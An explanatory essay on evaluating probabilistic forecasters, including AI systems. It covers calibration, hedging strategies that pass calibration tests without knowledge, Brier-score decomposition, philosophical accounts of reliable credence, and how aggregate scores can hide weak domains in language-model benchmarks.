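The opponent has to choose the weather without knowing how the coin will land, and both choices have the same small effect on average. A neighbouring pair like this, or a forecast with no gap, always exists because days with a 0% forecast can't be drier than predicted and days with a 100% forecast can't be wetter. When the two gaps differ, the forecaster weights the coin towards the forecast with the smaller gap. Using only the past record and a coin, the forecaster can keep the long-run calibration error to about half the spacing between the permitted forecasts, or 0.05 here, and a finer scale makes it smaller.

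Hart proves the same result in a different way. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, and therefore the true chance of rain each day. The forecaster can then forecast that chance, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a 70% forecast, the true chance was between 65% and 75%, and over enough days luck adds no more than about 5 points, so the error is at most 10 points. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every opposing strategy.

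John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then completes the argument. It applies to games in which both players have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If a player has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, the theorem guarantees one randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. Moving from a separate reply for each strategy to a single reply for all of them is valid here because the forecasts are rounded, the number of days is fixed and the players can randomise. This kind of reasoning is usually a mistake, just as the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that one person is the mother of every child.

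Hart's version shows that 1,000 forecasts are enough to keep the expected error to at most 10 percentage points, and a million are enough for 1 point. It proves that a suitable strategy exists without constructing it, whereas forecast hedging provides one. Both require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, so neither can be used on a benchmark that collects all its forecasts before any question resolves.

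Evaluators therefore have little reason to suspect that a well-calibrated AI system is secretly randomizing its forecasts. The theorem still matters because it shows that good calibration alone is not evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

### Stricter tests that ignorant experts can pass

More demanding checks can catch some ignorant forecasters, but not all. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on the odd-numbered days, and on the even-numbered days. It fails on days that follow two dry days, which are always wet. An evaluator could add that check and many others, but Foster and Vohra's survey describes a forecasting method that eventually passes every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out, whatever the sequence.

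In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem is not specific to calibration. He proved that if a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and someone who knows the true probabilities passes it at least 95% of the time, then a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. The proof uses the same reversal as Hart's. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could pass by announcing them, so by a minimax theorem there is a single randomised strategy that passes whatever the true probabilities are.

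The result is easiest to believe for a one-day test. Someone who correctly gives a 70% chance of rain must usually pass whether it rains or not, so the test can fail only people whose extreme forecasts were wrong, and anyone who says 50% will pass. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, which the theorem also covers.

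Theorists have found ways around Sandroni's result, most of them impractical. Foster and Vohra describe a test that can fail a forecaster at any time but never finally passes anyone, and that also considers what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. No ignorant forecaster can be confident of surviving this test forever, but exposing one may take an extremely long time. If the evaluator considers only the forecasts actually made, ignorance is enough to pass again. (An AI system can at least answer questions about invented histories more easily than a human expert can.)

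A more informative approach is to consider how much computing power an ignorant forecaster would need. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes encode a large number in binary, followed by its factors. Forecasters fail if they do not give the correct factors a high probability when they appear. A forecaster who already knows the factors passes easily, but one who doesn't would have to compute them, and there is no publicly known way to do that quickly on ordinary computers. A simple test can therefore be very hard to cheat, even though Sandroni proved that cheating is possible in principle.

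Evaluators can also make assumptions about the process being forecast. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues considered only processes that a forecaster can learn from data and eventually finish learning. In their test, the forecaster must name a date by which they will know enough to make sharp predictions about later frequencies. An informed forecaster can meet that deadline and pass, but an uninformed one cannot. However, the test may reject a correct forecaster if the assumption is wrong.

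### Scores that depend on knowledge

The simplest defence is to score discrimination along with calibration. Foster and Hart point out that no method can guarantee a low Brier score against every sequence. If rain is as random as a coin toss, nobody can expect a score below 0.25 in the long run. A forecaster can improve on that only by finding patterns in the weather.

In one of Foster and Hart's examples, rain usually lasts exactly two days. After a dry day and then a wet one, the next day is wet 90% of the time. After a dry day and then two wet ones, the next day is dry 90% of the time. A forecaster who notices this can put those days into two groups, each with an average Brier score of only 0.09. They identify expertise with this ability to sort days into groups with similar outcomes, whatever number the forecaster attaches to each group. A coin-tossing forecaster can be calibrated without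 this ability.

No fixed Brier score can serve as a pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the questions are. If 5% of the events in a set happen, someone who always says 5% scores 0.0475. That is much better than the 0.165 of the forecaster in the 100-question example, who had information about the events. Evaluators should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions. The outcome uncertainty is then the same for every forecaster, so any difference in their Brier scores comes from calibration and discrimination.

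Such comparisons also escape Sandroni's result to some extent. Foster and Vohra cite a test by Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein for two experts, one of whom knows the true probabilities. The test can identify the informed expert with any desired degree of confidence after a fixed number of forecasts. It works much like the running odds between Ana and Ben, which shift towards whoever assigned a higher probability to what happened. But if neither expert knows the true probabilities, both may still be able to produce forecasts that pass a comparative test, so winning a comparison does not show that a forecaster knows them.

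An evaluator who wants a separate calibration score can at least choose one that does not reward hedging. Hedging improved the score in the ten-event example because the evaluator measured gaps as percentages, which luck affects more in small groups. The evaluator could instead take the difference between the number of events predicted and the number that happened in each group, square it and add up the results. An honest forecaster would then expect 0.45 from each group of five, or 0.9 in total, and a hedger with one group of ten would also expect 0.9. For independent events, the expected total is always a fixed amount due to luck plus the squares of any biases, so no report has a lower expected total than an honest one.

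This measure doesn't penalize the hedger either, because someone who states the right average for a group is calibrated. It therefore has to be used with a measure of discrimination. It also works only if the forecaster commits to every forecast before learning any outcomes. After learning that 6 of the 10 events given a 70% chance had happened, the forecaster could still reduce the gap from 1 event to about 0.7 by giving 70% to another event that is almost certain to happen.

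### Calibeating

If anyone can achieve calibration mechanically, an expert can do so too and still use what they know. Suppose a forecaster's 70% forecasts have come true only 40% of the time. Changing them all to 40% afterwards removes the calibration error and keeps the same events grouped together, so the Brier score improves by exactly the squared calibration error. Foster and Hart call an improvement of at least this size "calibeating" the original forecaster.

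The correction is easy to make afterwards, when the frequencies are known. Foster and Hart prove that a simple rule does almost as well in real time. Whenever the original forecaster states a probability, the rule replaces it with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated that same probability. This works for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, without randomization.

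The guarantee allows for some loss while the rule is learning. If the original forecaster uses 11 different probabilities, the loss is at most about 0.06 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.009 after 10,000. The number of different probabilities has to be small compared with the number of forecasts, because the rule has no record to learn from when the forecaster states a probability for the first time. If an AI system reports probabilities to several decimal places, an evaluator would have to round them first.

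The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. For example, they may all be slightly different numbers, so each has only one outcome. Foster and Hart also give a randomised method that calibeats the original forecaster and is guaranteed to be calibrated. It runs a separate calibration procedure, like the one with the coin, for each probability that the original forecaster states.

These results concern the Brier score. In a paper posted in May 2026, Foster and Hart showed that the calibration results also hold for other proper scores if their penalties are bounded, a condition that excludes the log score. If a method's squared calibration error shrinks to zero, so does its calibration error under every such score.

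Calibeating a forecaster under one scoring rule does not guarantee calibeating it under another, as their ten-day example shows. Forecaster B gives a 20% chance of rain on the first five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on the last five, four of which are wet. Forecaster C gives 100% on two wet days, 0% on two dry days and 50% on the other six, three of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. C has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, so it calibeats B under that rule. But B has the better spherical score, 0.8246 against 0.8243. This small difference remains however many times the ten days repeat.

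The simple replacement rule also works for proper scores that change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail badly for a user who acts at a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, beginning with a dry one, and the original forecaster gives the same forecast every day. The rule replaces that forecast with the share of wet days so far, which is 50% before each dry day and slightly less than 50% before each wet day. A user who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would be wrong every day, while one who always carries an umbrella would be right half the time.

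Foster and Hart solve this by requiring calibration within each combination of the original forecast and the new one. In the ten-day example, C forecasts 50% on six days. B forecasts 20% on three of those days, all dry, and 80% on the other three, all wet. The two sets of forecasts together identify the weather on every day, but C's forecasts leave out the information in B's. A method that is calibrated within every combination calibeats the original forecaster under all proper scores with limited penalties.

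This stronger guarantee needs much more data. If both forecasters use 11 probabilities, there are 121 combinations to track, and the possible loss in Brier score after 10,000 forecasts is about 0.07 instead of 0.009.

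## Is a reliable predictor one with good scores or one that is well calibrated?

For yes-or-no beliefs, philosophers measure a method's reliability by the share of its beliefs that are true. A stated probability of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so this measure doesn't apply to methods that produce probabilities.

Counting how many of a method's claims came true, while ignoring the probabilities it gave them, is a poor measure of reliability, as Tang shows in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in a city, and a forecaster who knows this gives every day next month a 51% chance of rain. If it then rains every day, the forecaster counts as perfectly reliable, although 51% was far too low.

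That leaves two serious candidates, a good average score under a proper scoring rule and good calibration. They can rank the same methods differently.

### Blue jays and cardinals

In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn (2014) uses an example about birds to argue against the average score. A blue jay method looks for blue patches in trees and gives each one a 95% chance of being a blue jay. This is right, because few other things in trees are blue and 95% of the patches are blue jays. A cardinal method gives red patches a 70% chance of being cardinals, which is also right, because berries are red too and only 70% of the patches are cardinals. A timid blue jay method detects the same patches as the first method but gives each one only a 60% chance of being a blue jay.

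| Method | Stated probability | Observed frequency | Brier score | Squared calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Cardinal | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Timid blue jay | 60% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

The timid method is penalized 0.16 when the bird is there and 0.36 when it isn't, for an average of 0.17. It therefore scores better than the cardinal method, even though its probability is 35 points too low and the cardinal method's is exactly right. Dunn thinks the cardinal method should rank higher. Given only a red patch, no probability would be better than 70%, whereas the timid method could easily improve by raising its probability.

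Other proper scores have the same problem. Under the log score, the timid method averages −0.53 and the cardinal method −0.61. A calibrated method that always gives 60% has a Brier score of 0.24, and one that always gives 90% has a score of 0.09. Lower is better, so the more cautious method scores worse however long both run. Dunn objects that caution doesn't make yes-or-no beliefs less reliable. Someone who only predicts that "it will be cloudy or over 70 degrees" can be right as often as someone who predicts that it will be cloudy.

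According to Dunn, being close to the truth and matching the observed frequency go together in yes-or-no beliefs, but not always in probabilities. If the bird methods simply announced a bird at every patch, the blue jay method would be right more often, and its full confidence would also be closer to the observed frequency. A method that states probabilities can lower its confidence when the evidence is weaker, so it can match the frequency without being close to the truth each time. Dunn holds that reliability should mean matching the frequency.

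However, the example compares methods on different questions. Each method gives only one probability, so none of them discriminates between cases. In Murphy's decomposition, each method's Brier score is then its calibration error plus the outcome uncertainty, which is 0.0475 for blue patches and 0.21 for red ones. The cardinal method scores worse than the timid one only because red patches are harder to interpret. The Brier score correctly ranks the two blue jay methods, which are both used on blue patches. The example is therefore a good argument against comparing raw Brier scores across different sets of questions, but not against using them on a single set.

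### Reliability as calibration

Dunn proposes to measure a method's reliability by its squared calibration error alone. Yes-or-no beliefs fit this measure if we treat each as a probability of 1. The error is then the square of the share of beliefs that are false, so methods with a larger share of true beliefs rank as more reliable.

The measure covers claims the method would have made in similar circumstances as well as those it made. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to the first, third and fifth students to ask a question each day and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane often asks this professor questions and has always happened to come second, fourth or sixth. She has always heard the truth, but asking the professor is not a reliable method. To judge the method, we should keep the professor's habit fixed and vary the time of Jane's visits, because only the timing is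 an accident. Dunn admits that the line between accidents and stable patterns is vague.

This extension helps Dunn answer an objection from Alvin Goldman, who rejected a calibration measure in his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. If 70% of the claims a person has considered are true, that person could become perfectly calibrated by assigning each a probability of 70%. Dunn replies that if the 70% is a coincidence, the next batch of claims will have a different share of truths and the calibration will disappear.

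Sometimes the share of true claims is stable, though. Someone who considers every claim along with its negation can give everything 50% and stay calibrated forever. Dunn accepts that this person is perfectly reliable, but compares them to someone who sees a tiger running towards them and believes only that there either is or isn't a tiger. That belief is certain to be true, but it doesn't help them decide whether to run.

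Goldman changed his mind more than once. According to Dunn, Goldman extended the notion of reliability to probabilities in his 2010 essay on disagreement by measuring how close they are to the truth, but he was sympathetic to calibration in the introduction to his 2012 book.

Calibration does not measure how informative a method is, so Dunn adds a separate virtue called refinement. Suppose 100 patients each have one swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. One method considers only the swelling and gives every patient a 70% chance of a break. Another also considers pain. It gives a 50% chance to the 50 patients with little pain, 25 of whom have a break, and a 90% chance to the 50 with a lot of pain, 45 of whom have one. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but a doctor would prefer the one that considers pain.

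Refinement is what remains of the Brier score after subtracting the squared calibration error, so lower is better. It is 0.21 for the swelling method and 0.17 for the pain method. Murphy's terms define refinement as outcome uncertainty minus discrimination. Outcome uncertainty is the same for two methods that cover the same patients, so their refinement differs only if their discrimination does. Dunn suggests that refinement captures part of what Goldman called power, a method's capacity to answer the questions people want answered.

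Choosing a predictor by calibration alone can favor the less useful one. For example, one burglar alarm responds to a certain sound by reporting a 60% probability of a burglar, which is correct. Another responds to a certain shadow by reporting 96%, when the correct probability is 95%. The sound alarm is slightly more reliable on Dunn's measure, with an error of 0 against 0.0001, but its Brier score is much worse, at 0.24 compared with less than 0.05. If both alarms detect about the same number of burglars, the shadow alarm is clearly the one to buy.

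Dunn still wants to measure calibration separately, because people often need to take a probability at face value. If a witness is 60% confident that an attacker had brown hair, a juror needs to know whether 60% is the right figure, and the witness's uncertainty shouldn't count against that figure. A system's calibration is therefore worth publishing, but the burglar alarm example is a good reason not to rank systems by it.

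### Matching the evidence

Tang has a different objection to calibration. A forecaster who gives the base rate every morning, say a 20% chance of rain, is calibrated, but 20% is not a justified probability when the latest weather data point to a storm.

Tang also rejects the average Brier score as a measure of justification, because any method that gives probabilities between 0 and 1 falls short of a perfect score. Someone who sees only a silhouette that might be a horse should be unsure, and may be perfectly justified in giving an intermediate probability. A defender of the Brier score could compare each method only with the others available to the person, but Tang doubts that anyone can define "available" well enough. Someone might know that the street is dry and that rain would have made it wet, yet be unable to infer that it hasn't rained. Even if guessing is the best method available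 to them, their guess doesn't seem perfectly justified.

Tang's own account extends William Alston's idea of grounds, the evidence a belief rests on, to probabilities. A stated probability is justified if it meets two conditions:

- It roughly equals the frequency with which claims resting on the same ground are true.
- The person has no fuller evidence for which that frequency is different.

Suppose someone seems to see an elephant and is almost certain one is there, but remembers taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. Their confidence meets the first condition but not the second. The forecaster who always says 20% fails in the same way if the weather data are available. The frequencies include hypothetical cases, so a probability of 50% for heads can be justified even if only one coin exists and somebody tosses it only once.

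In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts justify the same probabilities. Pettigrew defines each method narrowly, by its evidence and its output, as in "on seeing a red patch, give a 70% chance that it is a cardinal". This method always gives the same probability, so it is calibrated exactly when 70% of red patches are cardinals, which is Tang's first condition.

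The agreement depends on this narrow definition. If we pool all the forecasts of the person who always says 20%, they are calibrated, and they are faulty only on Tang's account. Pettigrew also notes that Dunn doesn't claim that justification requires only calibration. The narrow definition comes from Comesaña, who accepts in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* that the accounts at least give the same verdicts. But Comesaña argues that the probability these accounts rely on must itself measure how far the evidence supports a claim. If so, the accounts can't explain justification in terms of frequencies alone, which reliabilists had hoped to do.

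Pettigrew finds a flaw in Tang's second condition too. A fair die has landed on 2 or 3. One player hears this, while another hears separately that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. Both ignore what they heard and give a 50% chance of an even number because the die is fair. Although both players know the same things, Tang's account faults only the one who heard two separate facts, because just one of the three numbers below 4 is even.

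Pettigrew therefore asks separately whether a probability matches the evidence it rests on and whether it matches all the evidence the person has. Evaluators can ask both questions about an AI system's forecasts. A forecast might match the three articles the system relied on but not a fourth that it retrieved and did not use.

### Why match a frequency at all?

Pettigrew thinks neither Dunn's account nor Tang's explains why a stated probability should match the frequency of true claims, rather than one of the many other things it could match, such as the share of people with the same evidence who believe the claim. The paper calls this gap the connection problem.

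Pettigrew starts from the idea that a probability is more accurate the higher it is when the claim is true, and the lower it is when the claim is false. Under any strictly proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, the best probability for someone who has seen a red patch is therefore 70%. On this view, people should match the frequency because that gives the best expected score their evidence allows.

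This removes much of the conflict between good scores and calibration. The cardinal method's Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone can achieve by seeing only the red patches. When the evidence is fixed, the calibrated probability is also the one that scores best. Good scores and calibration seem to conflict in the bird example because it compares a well-judged probability from weak evidence with a badly judged one from strong evidence.

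### Calibrated but incoherent

A system can also be calibrated while its probabilities violate the laws of probability. Suppose a diagnostic system uses only swelling to answer "Is the finger broken?" but uses swelling and pain to answer "Is the finger intact?" It gives a patient with little pain a 70% chance of a break and a 50% chance of an intact finger, which add up to 120%. Someone who paid 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the finger is broken, and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it is intact, would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1.

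The system is still perfectly calibrated on the 100 patients. Seventy of its 100 claims at 70% are true, as are 25 of the 50 at 50% and 5 of the 50 at 10%.

Beddor objects in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that Dunn's, Tang's and Pettigrew's accounts all allow fully justified probabilities to break these laws. The objection is strongest against calibration alone. The diagnostic system would fail Tang's second condition, because its 70% doesn't take into account information it has about pain. But Tang requires the probability to match the frequency only approximately, so small violations are still possible.

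Beddor wants to combine reliabilism with Bayesianism, the view that people's probabilities should obey the laws of probability and that people should update them on new evidence by a rule called conditionalization. Bayesians have trouble saying which probabilities people should start with. Someone can meet both requirements and still be certain that the moon is made of green cheese. Beddor adds a third requirement, that starting probabilities be accurate on average across relevantly similar situations.

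Suppose there are two such situations, one rainy and one sunny, and accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the rainy situation and 0.19 in the sunny one, for an average of 0.59. A forecast of 20% averages 0.66, and a forecast of 50% averages 0.75, the highest possible. In general, under any strictly proper score, the probability with the highest average accuracy for a claim is the share of similar situations in which the claim is true. These shares obey the laws of probability. For instance, the rainy and sunny shares must add up to 1.

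An incoherent system is therefore always less accurate than it could be. The diagnostic system has an average Brier score of 0.19 over both questions, and using pain for both would improve the score to 0.17.

Beddor makes a similar argument for updating. Suppose someone gives rain a 50% chance, then looks out of the window, and the weather is as it appears 90% of the time. Moving to 90% if it looks rainy and 10% if it doesn't raises their average accuracy from 0.75 to 0.91. However, conditionalizing from one's own starting probabilities is sure to be the most reliable method only if those probabilities were the most reliable to begin with. For example, a person who starts out expecting patterns to reverse will become less confident that the next emerald is green each time they see a green one.

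Beddor's measure is an average score, but it avoids Dunn's objection if the standard for "reliable enough" is, as Beddor suggests, the best score the person can achieve on the topic. The cardinal method's accuracy is 0.79, the most anyone can get from a red patch alone. The timid blue jay method's is 0.83, but it could have been 0.95, so only the cardinal method meets its standard. Tang's worry about what counts as available applies here too. Beddor accepts that people with limited abilities can be justified in probabilities that fall short of the ideal.

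### Choosing a method without knowing the true frequencies

These accounts tell people to match frequencies that they usually don't know. In *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, Clifton offers a more practical version called statistical reliabilism. It compares the available methods on a chosen measure, such as average Brier score on resolved cases, and recommends the best. A probability is then justified only relative to those alternatives and that measure.

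Clifton imagines two friends looking at flowers in a field. Each writes down a probability that a flower is a corncockle, and they check the answer in a guidebook. For the next flower, they should use the probability from whichever friend has the better Brier score so far.

If the next flower is in dim light, they could compare only their records on flowers in dim light. Those records are more relevant, but if half the flowers were in dim light, each average uses half as much data and its standard error is about 40% larger. Clifton concludes that using the fullest evidence is not automatically better. For the same reason, leaving out an expert's opinion can be better if the expert is unreliable enough.

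An average score also penalizes people for ignoring useful evidence, so it doesn't require a separate rule like Tang's second condition. In an example that Clifton takes from Pettigrew, someone draws a numbered ball from an urn in which half the balls are white. They can see that the ball is white, but they consider only its number and give a 50% chance that it is white. This method has a Brier score of 0.25, while a method that uses the colour has a score of 0.

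Clifton is not troubled by Tang's objection that a poor method could count as perfectly justified if it were the only one available. In that case people have nothing better to use yet, and they should treat the poor score as a reason to look for something better.

### Comparing systems on the same questions and on different ones

When two AI systems answer the same questions, an evaluator should rank them by a proper score, as Clifton recommends. Pettigrew and Beddor explain why accuracy is the right thing to measure. Someone who agrees with Dunn would report calibration and refinement separately, which helps users who take the system's probabilities at face value. Ranking by calibration alone would tie the two finger methods and favour the wrong burglar alarm.

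As a further check, Tang's account suggests regrouping a system's forecasts by information the system had but may not have used. The swelling method's 70% forecasts look perfectly calibrated until the evaluator separates the patients by pain and finds breaks in 50% of one group and 90% of the other.

Raw scores can mislead when systems answer different questions. Suppose system M has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions that resolve "yes" 10% of the time, and system N has a score of 0.20 on questions that resolve "yes" half the time. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.09 on M's questions and 0.25 on N's, so M did slightly worse than a constant forecast and N did better. Subtracting this baseline score, the outcome uncertainty, also corrects the order of the bird methods, leaving the two calibrated methods at 0 and the timid one at 0.1225.

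Even this correction doesn't prove N is the better forecaster, because N's questions may have been easy for anyone who looked up the facts. If a third system answered both sets and scored 0.08 on M's questions and 0.05 on N's, M would trail it by only 0.02 and N by 0.15. Ideally, evaluators would compare each system with Beddor's standard, the best achievable score, but they rarely know it. A strong system that has answered both sets is a practical substitute.

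Calibration errors are easier to compare than scores when systems have answered different questions, provided each system has made enough forecasts. They show whether events that a system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but not which system better distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones in its subject.

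## How can a good average hide a domain where the system is unreliable?

Suppose an AI system gives each of 1,000 claims an 80% chance of being true, and 800 turn out to be true. The system looks perfectly calibrated. But 900 of the claims belong to domain A and 100 to domain B, and the system's record is much worse in B.

| | Claims | True | Share true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 900 | 740 | 82.2% | 0.147 |
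| Domain B | 100 | 60 | 60.0% | 0.280 |
| Both | 1,000 | 800 | 80.0% | 0.160 |

The Brier score in domain B is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, more than 95% of batches of 100 would contain between 72 and 88 true claims.

The difference matters to people who act on the probabilities. Suppose acting on a true claim gains 1 point and acting on a false one loses 3, so acting is worthwhile only when the claim's probability of being true is above 75%. Someone who acts on every claim gains 260 points in domain A and loses 60 in domain B. Their total is a gain of 200, so they would not notice the loss in domain B if they looked only at the total.

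### Errors in opposite directions cancel

In domain A, 20 more claims came true than the system's probabilities implied, and in domain B, 20 fewer did. The two errors cancel, so the overall calibration error is zero. Measuring each domain separately reveals a gap of 2.2 percentage points in A and 20 in B, with an average of 4 points over all 1,000 claims. Narrower bins would not reveal these gaps, because every claim has the same stated probability.

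*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Adding enough easy questions to a test could therefore make an overconfident model look well calibrated on average, because the two kinds of error would offset each other.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions where it had to choose between set answers, it was always right, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. But on cases with conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 73%. That result comes from only nine trials. A calibrated model with 73% confidence would get four or fewer out of nine right about 7% of the time, and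 this was the worst of several conditions.

### A large domain outweighs a small one

Brier penalties are never negative, so they can't cancel each other out, but a small domain has little effect on their average. In the opening example, changing every 80% forecast in domain B to 60% would improve the score there from 0.28 to 0.24, but the overall score by only 0.004. Even if all 100 claims in B had been false, the overall score would have been 0.196, which is still better than the score for always saying 50%.

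This happens in real tests too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports Claude Opus 4.5's scores on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Its average Brier score works out at about 0.21 across the 215 questions in the listed categories, but it was 0.357 on the 19 questions in the "Mentions" category. Answering 50% on all 19 would have improved the score for that category by about 0.11, but the overall score by only about 0.01.

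Medical imaging researchers ran into the same problem before today's chatbots existed. A program could appear good at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays because many of the images showed patients who already had a chest drain. It could still miss many untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

Low accuracy in a large domain can also make a system look worse than it is elsewhere. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) tested 14 models on a set of factual questions. Film and entertainment was the largest domain and the one where the models were least accurate, so the overall score understates their accuracy on most other subjects.

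Evaluators can give every domain equal weight, which would change the overall Brier score in the opening example from 0.16 to 0.213. A weak small domain then has more influence, but the average still doesn't identify it. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains, and reports large differences in evenness across 19 benchmarks. It recommends publishing this measure next to the average. That would warn readers to look for a weak domain, but they would still need the separate scores to find it.

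### The question mix can reverse a ranking

A system can be better than another in every domain and still have the worse overall record, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose users have learned that system P is good at tax law, so they send it most of their tax questions and send system Q most of their geography questions.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 190 of 200 right (95%) | 720 of 800 right (90%) |
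| Tax law | 480 of 800 right (60%) | 100 of 200 right (50%) |
| All questions | 670 of 1,000 right (67%) | 820 of 1,000 right (82%) |

P is more accurate on both subjects but 15 points behind overall because most of its questions were hard. If each system had received equal numbers of questions on each subject and kept the same accuracy on each, P would have led 77.5% to 70%.

Giving both systems the same questions prevents this reversal for accuracy, the Brier score and any other score that averages over questions. But the mix of subjects can still determine which system scores better overall if each is better at a different subject. Suppose R has a Brier score of 0.10 on finance and 0.25 on sport, while S scores 0.15 on both. R has the better average if more than two-thirds of the questions are about finance, and S does if fewer are. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes simulations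 that drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, including one that copied the subject mix of the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Changing the mix reversed the order of some pairs of models.

One system can score higher than another on discrimination in every domain and still score lower overall, even when both answer the same questions. This can happen because the usual measure compares pairs of right and wrong answers, and in a combined test some of those pairs come from different domains.

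Suppose a model answers one question right and one wrong in each of two subjects. In medicine it gives 40% confidence to the right answer and 30% to the wrong one, and in geography it gives 90% and 80%. It scores 100% within each subject because the right answer always gets more confidence than the wrong one. When the subjects are combined, there are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the model ranks one pair backwards because its wrong answer in geography got more confidence than its right answer in medicine. Its combined score is therefore 75%. A rival that scored 80% within each subject and on the combined test would rank higher overall despite scoring lower in both subjects.

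Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in 11,019 answers from a small language model on four tasks. They compared 35 ways of estimating the model's uncertainty, in 595 pairs. In 66 of those pairs, one method beat the other on all four tasks but lost to it under some mix of them. This doesn't show that reversals are common, because the search covered every possible mix, including ones that would never occur in practice.

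Reversals aren't inevitable. In a separate test on distorted photographs, 15 of 18 comparisons had the same winner for every family of distortions, and no mix of the families could reverse any of the 15. For the language tasks, all 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues rescaled each method's scores to have roughly the same distribution on every task. But rescaling can remove useful information about which tasks the model is more likely to get wrong.

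### Differences in weighing scientific evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge biological hypotheses. Each model saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that another experiment, whose result was hidden, supported a hypothesis. The three domains were the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Each domain had 2,000 test questions, half with true hypotheses, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

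Claude Opus 5 had an average Brier score of 0.277. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the average suggests that its probabilities were worse than useless. But it scored 0.202 on genetic links, clearly better than 0.25, and did badly on drug effects (0.338) and gene survival (0.292). Someone studying genetic links would have been wrong to reject it because of the average. GPT-5.6 Sol had a worse average, 0.288, but beat Opus 5 on gene survival with 0.268.

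The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give better probabilities. To see whether the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar domain, they trained each version on two of the three domains and tested it on the third. The last column below shows each version's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training on all three. On genetic links, for example, training on all three domains improved the Brier score by 0.198, and training on the other two improved it by 0.052, or 26.3% as much.

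| Domain left out of training | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 70.0% |
| Gene survival | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 45.6% |
| Genetic links | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 26.3% |

The version not trained on genetic links averaged 0.223 across the three domains, clearly better than always saying 50%. But it scored much worse on genetic links alone, at 0.299.

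Igoe and colleagues then split the scores into calibration and discrimination. On the unfamiliar domain, the versions kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. Training seems to have taught the model a sensible range of probabilities without teaching it to tell true hypotheses from false ones in a new field. The researchers acknowledge that calibration may have carried over so well only because exactly half the hypotheses were true in every domain. A domain where 10% of hypotheses were true would be a harder test.

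### Differences in factual knowledge and confidence

Scores on factual tests also vary by domain. *AA-Omniscience*, the test that deducts a point for each wrong answer, has 6,000 questions in six domains. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. It led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so a laboratory choosing from the overall ranking might have overlooked it.

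Those scores are now out of date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 40 overall in 2026. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 55% wrongly. These figures imply that it answered about 61% of all questions correctly and about 21% wrongly. The overall score doesn't show whether the wrong answers were spread evenly or concentrated in one domain, such as law.

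A model's confidence can also be more informative on some subjects than on others. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each, split equally among six subject groups, and measured how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The average score was 75.0% for applied and professional subjects, 66.2% for natural science and 65.5% for formal reasoning, where 50% is no better than chance. Confidence was most informative in the applied subjects even though the models were least accurate there, so high accuracy in a domain does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful.

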